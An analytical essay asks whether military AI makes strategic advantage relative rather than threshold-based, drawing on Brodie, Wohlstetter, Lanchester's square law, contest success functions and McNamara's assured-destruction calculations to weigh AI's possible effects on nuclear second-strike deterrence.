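# Does Military AI Make Advantage Relative Rather Than Threshold-Based, and What Follows?

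## Deterrence by retaliation and the military uses of AI

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that in January 2026 the United States had about 3,700 usable nuclear warheads and China about 620. Strategists often regard this six-to-one gap as less important than it looks, because if China could still destroy American cities after absorbing an attack, it would have enough warheads to make the attack senseless. Some people argue that artificial intelligence (AI) has no such threshold, because the better system can neutralize the weaker one, so only the size of the lead matters. The question is whether they are right, and what would follow for crises, arms racing and arms control.

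### Brodie's argument from retaliation

Deterrence means keeping a state from acting by convincing it that the act isn't worth it. This can be done by denial, which means persuading a would-be attacker that the attack will fail, or by punishment, which means persuading it that the harm from retaliation will outweigh any gain. Nuclear deterrence relies mostly on punishment. Cortino and Murphy, in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe it as a guarantee that any attacker will suffer unacceptable harm in return.

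The American strategist Bernard Brodie set out the reasoning in *Implications for Military Policy* (Brodie, 1946), when only the United States had atomic bombs. He was answering the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had called the bombs weapons "of aggression, of surprise, and of terror". Brodie thought this was true only if the attacker had no need to fear retaliation. He argued that if the victim can hit back, defences will not save the attacker, because even when they shoot down nine bombers out of ten, the tenth gets through and destroys cities. The attacker may win the war and still suffer more physical destruction than any defeated country in history, and no victory is worth that. Under those conditions, Brodie wrote, it would make "relatively little difference" if one power had more bombs than its opponent.

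Nor does the threat have to be "100 per cent certain". A good chance of retaliation is sufficient, or even a belief that there is a good chance. A little arithmetic shows why. Let G be what the attacker hopes to gain, D the damage it would suffer in retaliation, and p its own estimate of the probability that retaliation comes. Attacking pays only if

G > p × D.

If an attacker values its cities a hundred times as much as what it could gain by attacking, it will be deterred if it believes the chance of retaliation against them, p, is above 1 per cent. Deterrence depends on this belief, whatever the true odds, which is why Brodie could write that "the prediction is more important than the fact".

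By the same inequality, a state that could push p close to zero would have little to fear, and the argument would fail. Brodie saw that a monopoly on the bomb could have this effect, though he expected the one the United States then held to be short-lived. He thought a great lead in the aircraft or rockets that deliver the bombs could also matter a lot, but only until both sides reached "a certain common level", after which further development might matter little. This is an early statement of threshold advantage, in which security comes from having enough.

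Brodie therefore recommended spreading the retaliatory force across many widely separated reservations, with its own communications and with its bombs underground where possible. Its commander should have the authority to act once it was certain that atomic bombs were hitting the country, since the supreme command might already be dead. Brodie wrote that the main purpose of armed forces now had to be to avert wars rather than to win them, as it had been until then.

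### First strike and second strike

Brodie's conclusion holds only if the weaker side's weapons survive an attack, and in the 1950s many commentators assumed that they would. The journalist Richard Rovere imagined a Soviet Union with 10,000 warheads, each on its own missile, facing an America with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere thought a Soviet attack would still be madness. Wohlstetter (1958) calculated the bombers' chances in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. Even at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater, each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it. America would almost certainly have no bombers left to retaliate with, and so no deterrent.

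Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, pressed the distinction between first and second strikes, which has organized the subject ever since. A first strike is an attack launched before the enemy has used its own nuclear weapons. A second strike is the retaliation a country can deliver with whatever it has left after such an attack, and second-strike capability is the ability to deliver it. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a university course page, describes the second strike as presumably always the weaker of the two. Deterrence therefore depends on the force that remains after the worst attack the enemy can mount, and counting the warheads in each arsenal can badly mislead.

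Counterforce attacks target an opponent's weapons and the systems that support them, while countervalue attacks target its cities and industry. A first strike that aims to disarm is counterforce, but the retaliation threatened to deter it is usually countervalue.

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for any retaliatory force. It must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences, and destroy its targets even if the enemy has sheltered or evacuated them. A weapon has to clear every hurdle, so the chances multiply, and an attacker can stop most of the retaliation by being extremely good at one thing. If, purely for illustration, each of 620 warheads had an 80 per cent chance at each of the five wartime hurdles, about 200 would destroy their targets. If the attacker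 cut the chance of surviving the first blow to 5 per cent and the other chances stayed the same, about 13 would.

The decision to retaliate is a special case because an attack may destroy some missiles and spare others, but the whole force fails if the launch order never goes out.

When both sides have a secure second strike, neither can attack without losing its own society, a condition called mutual assured destruction. Accounts differ on when the United States and the Soviet Union reached it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, trace the shift to the early 1960s, while the course page dates mutual deterrence from 1968. Under these conditions even a defence can look threatening, because missile interceptors that could never stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles left after a first strike. The two superpowers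 agreed to limit interceptors in 1972.

### Silos, launchers, submarines and bombers

States protect their retaliatory forces mainly by choosing where to put them. Kristensen and Korda give these estimates for January 2026:

| Basing | United States | China | What protects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silos | 400 missiles | 320 silos for the DF-31B missile | Concrete, and the sheer number of targets |
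| Mobile launchers | None | 132 for intercontinental missiles | Movement and concealment on land |
| Submarines | 14, with up to 280 missiles | 6, with up to 72 missiles | Concealment at sea |
| Bombers | 65 | 20 | Leaving the runway before the attack arrives |

Strategists usually group the land-based missiles together and speak of a "triad" of land, sea and air forces. The mix is useful because an attacker has to solve a different problem for each kind of basing. Satellites can photograph a silo, so hitting it depends on accuracy and the number of warheads, while the hard part of attacking a submarine is finding it.

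China's forces are changing quickly. The US Defense Department assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields, but it is unknown whether any of them carry nuclear warheads. Kristensen and Korda believe that most Chinese warheads are still stored away from their launchers, with perhaps 34 deployed. A surprise attack in peacetime would therefore meet a very different force than an attack after weeks of tension.

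Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people and systems that warn of an attack and carry launch orders. American NC3 has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

A state can also avoid relying on its missiles to survive an attack by launching them on warning. This means firing on sensor evidence of an attack, before any warhead has landed. The Defense Department believes that China is moving towards this posture. It reports that Chinese satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. China's stated policy remains that it will never use nuclear weapons first. Launching on warning makes silos much less attractive as targets, but it also makes a false alarm far more dangerous.

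### Two kinds of stability

Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a confrontation. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the idea its first full treatment in 1960. If two states can each destroy much of the other's force on the ground, each has a reason to strike first. Each also knows that the other has the same reason, which makes waiting look even worse. They could end up in a nuclear war that neither wanted because one decided that striking was less risky than waiting to be struck. Schelling argued that this fear of surprise attack could turn a bad crisis into a catastrophe, though he did not think it was the only way a nuclear war could start, or even necessarily the main one.

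*Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) defines a crisis as stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. This definition excludes a state that uses nuclear weapons because it is losing a conventional war. Acton also points out that a frightened state need not launch everything it has. It might use one or two weapons to scare its opponent into backing down, and Acton considers this much more likely than an all-out attempt to disarm the enemy.

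Arms-race stability, the slower counterpart of crisis stability, exists when neither side feels pushed to enlarge or improve its nuclear force by the worry that its rival would gain a meaningful advantage from going first in a future crisis. Acton treats the two as one phenomenon on different timescales, and the historical cases support this fairly well. In October 1969, during a border crisis with the Soviet Union, the Chinese defence minister Lin Biao put China's nuclear forces on alert for fear of an imminent attack, a step that took days at most. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the Americans had examined a first-strike plan the previous summer. This seems to have contributed to the decision to send missiles to Cuba, which took months. Building new submarines or silos takes years. In each case a state that doubts its force would survive acts on that doubt,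 and its rival then has to work out what the action means.

Non-nuclear weapons can also threaten a nuclear force. Acton includes precise conventional missiles, which might destroy nuclear weapons before launch, and interceptors, which might stop the rest. The actual effectiveness of these systems is only part of what matters, because a state that fears they could work may act on that fear. AI is relevant in the same way, because it might help an attacker over one of Wohlstetter's hurdles.

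### What military AI covers

*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) uses "AI" as a catch-all for computing techniques that solve complex problems which once required human thought, such as interpreting images, handling language and controlling machines through multi-step tasks. None of these techniques is itself a weapon. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) follows the political scientist Michael Horowitz in calling AI a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to the atomic bomb. Electricity greatly helped armies and navies, but always by making something else work better.

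Five uses matter most for deterrence:

- Intelligence analysis and targeting. AI can go through far more satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals than human analysts can, and faster. For a state trying to find mobile launchers, this is the obvious attraction.
- Cyber operations. Attackers can use AI to find flaws in software and write the code that exploits them. Defenders can use it to find the same flaws first, or to spot an intruder.
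- Autonomous weapons, which Bruun and colleagues describe as systems that, once activated, identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Governments are still arguing over the wording. India and Japan want a weapon to count only if it does all three, partly so that ordinary guided missiles stay outside any future rules, while most states think that "select" already covers "identify".
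- Decision support, meaning software that summarizes a situation, models scenarios or recommends a course of action. The Pentagon's plan for connecting its forces has three stages, "sense, make sense, and act", and Fujimoto and Benz place AI at the heart of the middle one. The plan also covers links to NC3. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI's present role inside NC3 systems is mostly in maintenance, training and routine monitoring.
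- Faster weapons research. AI can help to design components, run simulations and write the software that modern weapons depend on. This is the least direct of the five, but a lead here could feed into all the others.

Even people who expect superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, tend to describe its military importance in terms of uses like these. Lonergan cites the *AI 2027* scenario, which describes the effects of superintelligence on hacking, robotics, biological weapons and forecasting.

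A lead in AI therefore differs from a lead in warheads. An American advantage would threaten China's second strike only if it improved a specific capability, such as finding launchers or getting into a command network, and China could use its own AI to hide the launchers and guard the network. The size of the advantage is also hard to know, because outsiders can't count software from orbit as they can silos, and a state that shows off a cyber capability gives its rival a chance to fix the flaw. Lonergan notes that this secrecy, together with the opacity of the models themselves, makes AI a poor instrument for signalling strength. This seriously complicates deterrence, because Brodie's inequality depends on p, the attacker's own guess about whether retaliation will come, and with AI on both sides the attacker would have much less information on which to base that guess.

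## What threshold and relative advantage mean

Threshold advantage means that a state's security depends on having enough of a capability, after which a rival's further gains change little. Relative advantage means that its security depends on how its capability compares with its rival's, however much of it both have. When advantage is relative, neither the United States nor China would be safer if both doubled the capability, and if only one did, the other would be less safe.

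A military advantage is threshold-based if there is a level of capability above which a state's security hardly depends on its rival's capability. It is relative if no such level exists, because whatever capability the state reaches, a rival with some greater capability would defeat it. In nuclear strategy, the threshold is the deterrent floor, the minimum retaliatory capability that protects a state from attack however superior its rival is.

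No force could survive a rival with unlimited powers, so when strategists say a force is enough "whatever" the rival's superiority, in practice they mean any superiority the rival might plausibly reach while the force is in service. People who expect AI to speed up weapons research think this range is about to get much wider.

### Weapons that have to fight their like

A quick test for distinguishing threshold from relative advantage is whether a weapon has to defeat its own kind to do its job. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz quotes Brodie's point that weapons that "do not have to fight their like" do not become useless when better ones appear.

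Battleships did have to sink or drive off the enemy's battleships, so a ship's value depended on how it would fare against them. HMS Dreadnought, which the Royal Navy launched in 1906, carried ten 12-inch guns, while most earlier battleships had four. Waltz notes that the range and firepower of these guns made older battleships obsolete. The older ships could still shell a port as well as before, but they were no longer likely to survive a fight with the new type. This applied to Britain's own older ships too. When the naval powers later negotiated limits, they bargained over the ratios between their fleets.

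The damage a warhead does to a city doesn't depend on how good the other side's missiles are. A Chinese warhead built in the 1990s would destroy Los Angeles just as thoroughly even if the United States deployed a better missile next year.

But what a weapon is used for matters as much as the weapon itself. If China aimed the same warhead at an American silo, the warhead would have to arrive before the missile inside had launched, and its value would depend on what the Americans did to protect or launch that missile. Brodie described a similar change in bombers. With ordinary explosives, bombing worked cumulatively, over a long campaign, so the bombers had to keep winning battles in the air, whereas a bomber with an atomic bomb has to get through only once.

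Waltz added that although a state's nuclear forces don't have to fight an opponent's nuclear forces, they do have to survive an attack by them, which he called "a much simpler problem to solve". Much of the dispute about AI is over whether surviving will remain simpler than fighting.

### Lanchester's square law

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester developed the standard model of relative advantage during the First World War. In *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), he argued that ground gunners would rarely hit a high-flying aeroplane, so an army would have to send up "armed machines of its own kind" to destroy it. The book also gives a simple theory of what happens when two such forces meet.

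Let A and B be the number of units on each side, and let a and b be the rates at which one unit on each side destroys enemy units. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemies are still shooting:

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives a quantity that stays the same throughout the battle:

aA² − bB² = constant.

If the constant is positive, A wins. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness per unit times the square of its numbers, which is why the result is called the square law.

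Suppose two forces of 100 fight, and A's units are 50 per cent more effective. Setting b at 1 and a at 1.5, the constant is 15,000 − 10,000 = 5,000. When B has nothing left, 1.5A² = 5,000, so A has about 58 units. It has destroyed an equal force and kept more than half of its own. The reason is that every unit B loses also reduces the fire on A, so an early lead feeds on itself. Much smaller differences in quality are also enough to win:

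| A's advantage per unit | A's survivors, out of 100, when B has none |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 10 |
| 10 per cent | 30 |
| 50 per cent | 58 |
| 100 per cent | 71 |

Building more units doesn't help if both sides do it. With 1,000 units each, A would finish with about 577, the same share as before. If both sides' weapons became ten times deadlier, the battle would end sooner with the same number of survivors. The advantage is relative because no quantity of these weapons is enough in itself.

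Numbers count for more than quality in this model because they enter the formula squared. B could cancel A's 50 per cent advantage in quality by fielding 123 units instead of 100. Airminded's *The air strategist as business guru* (2006) explains where the square comes from. In hand-to-hand fighting a soldier can only engage whoever is within reach, but at range everyone in the army can fight at once, so a bigger army inflicts casualties faster. An army of 500 could therefore beat two armies of 250 one after the other, and by Lanchester's equations it would have about 354 soldiers left. Better AI software makes each drone more effective, but a state with worse software and more factories might still win by fielding more drones.

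The law rests on strong assumptions. Every unit can see and shoot at the enemy throughout, destroys one target at a time, and immediately moves on to another. Losses build up gradually, so neither side wipes out the other in an opening salvo. Nobody hides, retreats or sends reinforcements, and both sides' effectiveness stays fixed. The Strategist's *Geek of the week* points out that tactics, posture and mobility matter in real wars, and that such models work best when the two sides' weapons are about equally effective. This makes them less suited to predicting the effects of a very large lead in AI.

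Concealment matters most for nuclear forces. If A and B couldn't see each other and fired blindly into the area where the enemy was, each side's losses would depend on how many weapons were firing at it and how many targets it had there to hit. The squares would then disappear from the formula. In the example, A would still win, but with 33 survivors instead of 58.

### Two hundred launchers

Suppose a state has 200 launchers, each carrying one weapon, and its rival will not attack if it expects 20 weapons to arrive in retaliation. If p is now the chance that a first strike destroys any given launcher, then on average 200(1 − p) launchers survive.

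| Chance of destroying each launcher (p) | Launchers that survive | Weapons that arrive if interceptors stop half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 5 |

Without interceptors, an attacker that destroys 160 launchers is no better off than one that destroys none. Deterrence fails only when p exceeds 0.9. Interceptors that stop half of the surviving weapons lower that threshold to 0.8. Pimpale describes this effect in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, writing that missile defence gives an attacker "greater tolerance of an imperfect counterforce strike".

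More generally, if a state has N launchers, needs K weapons to arrive, and faces interceptors that stop a share q of what it fires, deterrence holds as long as

N(1 − p)(1 − q) ≥ K.

The result depends heavily on the 20 in the example, which is only an assumption. If one arriving weapon is enough to deter, deterrence fails only when p exceeds 0.995, but if it takes 100, the limit is 0.5. The analysts Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, whom Rodriguez interviewed, think that even a 95 per cent effective first strike would leave the stakes unchanged. In this example ten weapons would still arrive, so they are in effect setting K at ten or lower. Waltz similarly argued that once leaders are wondering whether they would lose two cities or ten, they stop thinking about running risks and start worrying about how to avoid them.

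The cutoff is also less sharp than it looks in the table, which shows averages. If each launcher's survival is independent of the others', the chance that at least 20 survive is about 98 per cent when p is 0.85, slightly above 50 per cent at 0.9, and well under 1 per cent at 0.95.

Often, though, the launchers' fates won't be independent. Suppose the attacker plans to disable the whole force through its command network, with a 90 per cent chance of complete success and a 10 per cent chance of complete failure. An average of 20 launchers still survive, but the actual number will be either zero or all 200, so the same value of p can involve very different risks. Here the attacker runs a one-in-ten risk of full retaliation. By Brodie's reasoning, it should still hold back if it values what it would lose at more than ten times what it hopes to gain.

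The example separates damage from survival, which the word "threshold" tends to merge. Damage saturates, since the fiftieth warhead on a country's cities adds much less to the deterrent than the first few. Survival depends on a contest between the side that hides and protects launchers and the side that finds and destroys them. For an average of 20 launchers to survive, a state needs 20/(1 − p), where p is the chance that its rival destroys any given launcher. That is 200 launchers if p is 0.9, 400 if it is 0.95 and 2,000 if it is 0.99. The state therefore has to build more launchers as its rival gets better at destroying them, even though the number of weapons that must arrive stays the same.

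According to The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, Waltz held that "force comparisons are irrelevant" if no state can be confident of disarming another by striking first. His claim depends on that condition. In The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, Waltz wrote that the United States had far more warheads than deterrence required, though it would obviously not cut them below what it thought a second strike needed. The surplus gives a state some protection against an unforeseen rise in p, even though it looks wasteful if one considers only the damage.

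Whether that protection lasts depends partly on how fast research advances. OpenAI asks readers to imagine that by 2030 AI has made research on undersea sensing ten times faster. In that case, by the time the last of the twelve new American submarines first deployed, the science would already be fifty years beyond the point it was otherwise expected to reach when those submarines retired. This thought experiment concerns the pace of research and doesn't show that anyone will be able to find submarines.

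Thresholds also make mistakes about the balance less dangerous. Waltz points out that in 1914 Germany and France both hoped to win, although they believed their forces were quite evenly matched. In a contest that close, a small misjudgement can make a losing war look like a winning one. With a threshold, an attacker that believes p is 0.7 when it is really 0.5 has made a large mistake, but it reaches the same decision as it would have with the correct value. Small mistakes are still dangerous near the threshold, where confusing 0.88 with 0.92 could start a war, and with AI it may be hard to know how near the threshold is. Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* puts "threshold observability" among the most obvious differences between AI and nuclear weapons.

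### Contest success functions

Economists have a more general way to describe contests like these. A contest success function gives each side's chance of winning, or its share of the prize, as a function of how much effort both sides put in. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, who review the theory behind these functions, note that people use them to study conflict, sports, tournaments and lobbying. Two forms are especially useful here, and Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared them. If W is A's chance of winning, and A and B are the two efforts, the ratio form is

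W = Aᵐ / (Aᵐ + Bᵐ)

and the difference form is

W = 1 / (1 + e^(k(B − A))).

The numbers m and k measure how decisive an advantage is. Suppose A puts in 150 and B puts in 100. In the ratio form, A wins 60 per cent of the time if m is 1, 77 per cent if m is 3 and 98 per cent if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the stronger side becomes certain to win, and Hirshleifer observes that this extreme is Lanchester's model.

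In the difference form, A's chance of winning depends on the absolute gap between the two efforts. With k at 0.04, a lead of 50 gives A an 88 per cent chance, whether the efforts are 150 and 100 or 1,050 and 1,000. In the ratio form with m at 3, A's chance would fall from 77 per cent at the lower efforts to 54 per cent at the higher ones, because a gap of 50 is a much smaller proportion of the higher efforts. "The size of the lead" can therefore mean either the absolute gap or the proportional one, and people who say that only the lead matters in AI seldom specify which.

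Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit an idealized battlefield, where there is nowhere to hide, both sides have full information and weapons never lose their effectiveness. The difference form suits conflicts with sanctuaries, poor information and a winner who gets tired or distracted. If one side makes no effort and the other makes some, the first side gets nothing in the ratio form but keeps a small chance in the difference form. A conflict involving hidden nuclear forces seems closer to the difference form, though AI that is better at finding targets would presumably move it toward the ratio form.

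Neither form contains a floor, because B can push A's chance towards zero with enough effort. To get a floor, the contest has to feed into something that saturates. Suppose the share of launchers that survive follows the ratio form, with the defender's effort at hiding set against the attacker's effort at finding. The state in the example can deter as long as a tenth of its launchers survive. To break deterrence, the attacker has to put in more than nine times the defender's effort if m is 1, more than three times if m is 2, about 2.1 times if m is 3, and about 1.25 times if m is 10.

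This means evidence can bear on the disagreement about AI. Someone who thinks AI leaves no floor can accept that damage saturates, as long as they also think that a state with a modest lead in finding launchers would find nearly all of them. Someone who thinks the floor will hold has to think either that a state with even a large lead would miss many launchers, or that hiding is so much easier than finding that no rival could get far enough ahead.

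The two forms also differ on whether both sides can settle on spending nothing, so relative advantage doesn't always lead to an all-out race. Hirshleifer showed that they can't in the ratio form, because the smallest effort by either side would raise its chance of winning from half to certainty. In the difference form, if the prize is worth 100 to each side and k is 0.04, both do best by spending nothing and splitting it. If the prize is instead worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, the first spends about 66 and gets 93 per cent of it, while the second spends nothing and keeps the remaining 7 per cent. Ewerhart and Sun extend the model to any number of players in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* and find that when luck plays a large or moderate part, at most one player makes any effort.

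### Missile defence, one-time pads and biological weapons

The definitions should give sensible answers even in cases they weren't designed for. Missile defence is a problem if the test is read literally. Interceptors never fight other interceptors, so they would be classed with warheads aimed at cities. But an interceptor has to hit a missile, and the other side can build more missiles or add decoys. The test works better if the question is whether a weapon has to overcome something a rival can improve. Missile defence then counts as relative, which seems right.

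But a city-destroying warhead now passes the test only while defences are poor. Waltz accepted this: though he argued that advances in technology didn't matter much, he made an exception for a breakthrough in missile defence. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) make the same concession in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. They write from Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and say that long-range missiles would make less sense if anyone achieved the aims of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a missile shield.

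Saturation makes interception very hard, though. A defence that stops 90 per cent of 200 warheads lets 20 through, and it would have to stop 99.5 per cent to let only one through. If a successful first strike left only 20 weapons, the 90 per cent defence would let two through.

Encryption has the purest threshold. With a one-time pad, the sender combines a message with a random key that is at least as long as the message and is used only once. An eavesdropper who intercepts seven scrambled letters can find a key that turns them into ADVANCE and another that turns them into RETREAT, and has no reason to think one key likelier than the other. Even a superintelligence with unlimited computing power would learn only the message's length, so once the key is long enough, the outcome does not depend on y.

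Most encryption, by contrast, is secure only relative to the attacker's mathematical knowledge, because it relies on problems that attackers don't know how to solve quickly, such as finding the factors of very large numbers. Generous and colleagues estimate that a team of half a dozen mathematicians might cost a million dollars for each promising but unlikely approach to factoring. They say AI agents can generate and test a thousand new factoring algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Each of these attempts can be worth making even if it is far less likely to succeed than the human team's.

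Even the pad protects a message only under certain conditions. The key must be truly random, delivered secretly and never reused. In the 1940s American codebreakers read some Soviet messages because the Soviet Union had issued duplicate pages of its pads. A spy, or an AI that breaks into the computer where someone types the message, can get the text without breaking the cipher. As with the launchers, the protection is absolute once the conditions hold, and the two sides compete over whether they do.

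Biological weapons fall between the pad and the interceptor. They resemble a threshold capability because a contagious pathogen doesn't have to defeat the rival's pathogens, and because it multiplies by itself, so a large stock adds little to a small one. But a defender may be able to limit the harm with vaccines, drugs and filtered air. Brodie drew the same distinction in 1946, pointing out that both sides in the Second World War had gas masks and decontamination units to neutralize poison gas, but nothing comparable existed for the atomic bomb.

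AI could help an attacker design biological agents that existing medicines don't stop, or help a defender develop new medicines faster. Generous and colleagues consider a distributed system of rapid countermeasures, but they aren't sure it would work, partly because governments have been very reluctant to fund defenses against threats that may never materialize. They also worry about attacks that nobody can confidently trace. Brodie thought it "almost too preposterous" that the victim of an atomic attack might not know where the bombs had come from. An epidemic would be much harder to trace than an atomic attack, and an attacker who expects to stay anonymous has no reason to fear retaliation, however secure the victim's launchers are.

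### Three claims about AI

People who say that AI has no threshold may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may offer little support for the others.

The most modest claim is that when AI forces face each other, no fixed level of capability is enough regardless of what the opponent has. This follows almost by definition if a drone swarm's job is to destroy the other side's drones, and Lanchester's equations give a rough idea of the consequences. The claim won't hold for every military use of AI. A state that wants software to translate intercepted messages or schedule repairs may well reach a point where better software hardly helps, whatever its rival has.

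A second claim is that AI can remove the nuclear floor. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* defends a version of it, arguing that countries with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures quickly enough to keep a credible deterrent. The article also says that an attacker must destroy all of the victim's nuclear weapons and meet several requirements at once, including preventing a launch on warning. Winning every drone battle would not achieve this, because a state that had lost its entire drone fleet could still launch 20 nuclear warheads at the enemy's cities.

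The third and most ambitious claim is that overall military power becomes purely relative. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote him and identify two conditions for this to hold. Superintelligence would have to bring an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability, because rivals could keep up with a gradual one. It would also have to undermine nuclear retaliation. They write, "Advantage is necessarily relative", and treat this as a reason to doubt that one state would pull far ahead. Even if the size of a lead matters, it doesn't follow that any state will have a large one.

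*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) starts from the same broad picture and predicts how states will behave. It argues that a rival with vastly more powerful AI would be a severe national security emergency, so superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in ...". States might well behave this way even if the nuclear floor still held, because they would be acting on fear of what the rival's AI could do. Evidence that governments are alarmed is therefore weak evidence that the floor no longer holds.

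All military power would become relative only if the weaker state lost today's nuclear floor and could not replace it. Generous and colleagues suspect it may be impossible to fix existing nuclear systems as fast as AI finds weaknesses in them, so they recommend preparing many different means of retaliation that don't all fail in the same way. They think constant innovation could probably always preserve the ability to respond with consequences an aggressor would find unacceptable, but they warn that it could also set off a destabilizing arms race.

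## Whether nuclear deterrence was ever a matter of thresholds alone

If security during the Cold War already depended partly on how a state's nuclear forces compared with its rival's, AI would change less than the contrast with nuclear weapons suggests. Strategists have argued since the 1960s about how much retaliation is enough to deter an attack and whether a state can count on delivering it.

### Jervis and the nuclear revolution

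The fullest statement of the threshold view is *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), by the political scientist Robert Jervis. Before nuclear weapons, a state protected its cities by defeating the enemy's armed forces, so it had to care how its own forces compared with theirs. Jervis argued that mutual assured destruction was a revolution because a state could now defeat the enemy's forces and still be destroyed.

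Jervis expected the superpowers to avoid war with each other and to have few serious crises. He also expected the status quo to be easier to defend than to overturn, and the nuclear balance to have little to do with who got their way in a dispute. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* explains that his theory, taken to its conclusion, implies that rational states would have "no incentive to pay attention" to whether the balance favoured their opponents.

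Both superpowers paid a great deal of attention to the relative strength of their nuclear arsenals. Jervis thought this was a mistake, and in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984) he accused American planners of treating nuclear weapons like ordinary ones. This makes the theory that deterrence depends only on thresholds hard to test, because an arms race could mean that the theory is wrong or that governments misunderstood their situation. It helps to ask whether they had good reason to doubt that enough of their weapons would survive a first strike.

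### McNamara's table

The Pentagon's attempt to quantify how much destruction was enough for deterrence began with a memo that Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, sent to President Kennedy in November 1962. *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues, 2001) reproduces the key passage, in which McNamara wrote that nobody could say precisely how much destruction would deter the Soviet Union, but that killing a quarter of its people and destroying more than two-thirds of its industry would mean its end "as a national society". He called the ability to do this "assured destruction".

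The table below shows McNamara's estimates of what one-megaton American warheads would do to Soviet cities, assuming few fallout shelters. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Deaths per extra warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 11% | 50% | 250,000 |
| 200 | 46 | 19% | 65% | 210,000 |
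| 400 | 68 | 28% | 74% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 94 | 39% | 77% | 65,000 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 45% | 79% | 37,500 |
| 1,600 | 118 | 49% | 80% | 22,500 |

The returns diminish because the attacker runs out of big cities. McNamara noted that beyond about 850 warheads, each new one would fall on a town of fewer than 20,000 people. Bigger warheads don't help much either. The area a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the yield, so a warhead ten times as powerful destroys only about 4.6 times the area.

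McNamara placed the "knee" of the curve, the point where it flattens, at 400 megatons. This is reasonable for industry, since doubling the attack to 800 megatons destroys only another 3 per cent. The curve for deaths flattens much more gradually, and the same doubling kills another 26 million people. Setting the threshold at 400 therefore depended on judging that those further deaths would add little to deterrence.

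According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on their 1971 book, the former Pentagon officials Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith described the standard as a judgement that the defence secretary reached and that the president, Congress and apparently the public accepted. They put the requirement at killing 20 to 25 per cent of the population and destroying half of industry. They estimated that 200 megatons would kill 21 per cent of the population and destroy 72 per cent of industry, somewhat more than in the earlier table. By those figures, half the megatonnage at McNamara's knee would have met the requirement.

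The threshold also depended partly on what the Soviet Union did. McNamara calculated that a nationwide shelter programme would cut the deaths from 400 warheads from 28 to 21 per cent of the population. Interpolating between his figures suggests that shelters would raise the number of warheads needed to kill a quarter of the population from about 330 to about 560. But shelters could raise the threshold only by a limited amount. Enthoven and Smith reported that missile defence had a similarly limited effect. Their office's studies found that deaths in a nuclear war would be very high whether the United States defended 52 cities, 25 or none.

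McKinzie and colleagues repeated the exercise with 1999 populations and modern 475-kiloton warheads. They calculated that 51 warheads would threaten a quarter of Russia's population, 124 a quarter of America's, and 368 a quarter of China's. By McNamara's criterion, China would need to land 124 such warheads on the United States, equal in number to about a fifth of its current arsenal.

All these figures are for warheads that reach their targets, so they don't show how many the United States would have left after a Soviet attack. McNamara's memo also allowed spending beyond assured destruction if the extra forces helped limit damage to the United States. One way to limit damage is to destroy the enemy's missiles before they launch, so even McNamara, who defined the threshold, left room for counterforce.

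### Building far past enough

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the United States had over 6,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 300, according to *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962*. The Soviet Union then spent two decades catching up. In 2001, ten years after the Soviet Union dissolved, the United States and Russia still had more than 14,000 strategic warheads between them. McKinzie and colleagues estimated that one American submarine carrying 192 warheads could cause more than 50 million casualties.

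Some surplus is sensible if an attack might destroy most of the force, but this does not easily explain the whole surplus. A dispute in the 1970s shows that planners had other concerns too. American officials worried that improved Soviet missiles could destroy American land-based missiles in their silos. Yet according to an estimate from the time, quoted in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), American submarines, bombers and surviving land-based missiles could still have destroyed "more than 70 percent of the Soviet economic value". If deterrence required only assured destruction, the improvement in Soviet missiles had changed nothing important.

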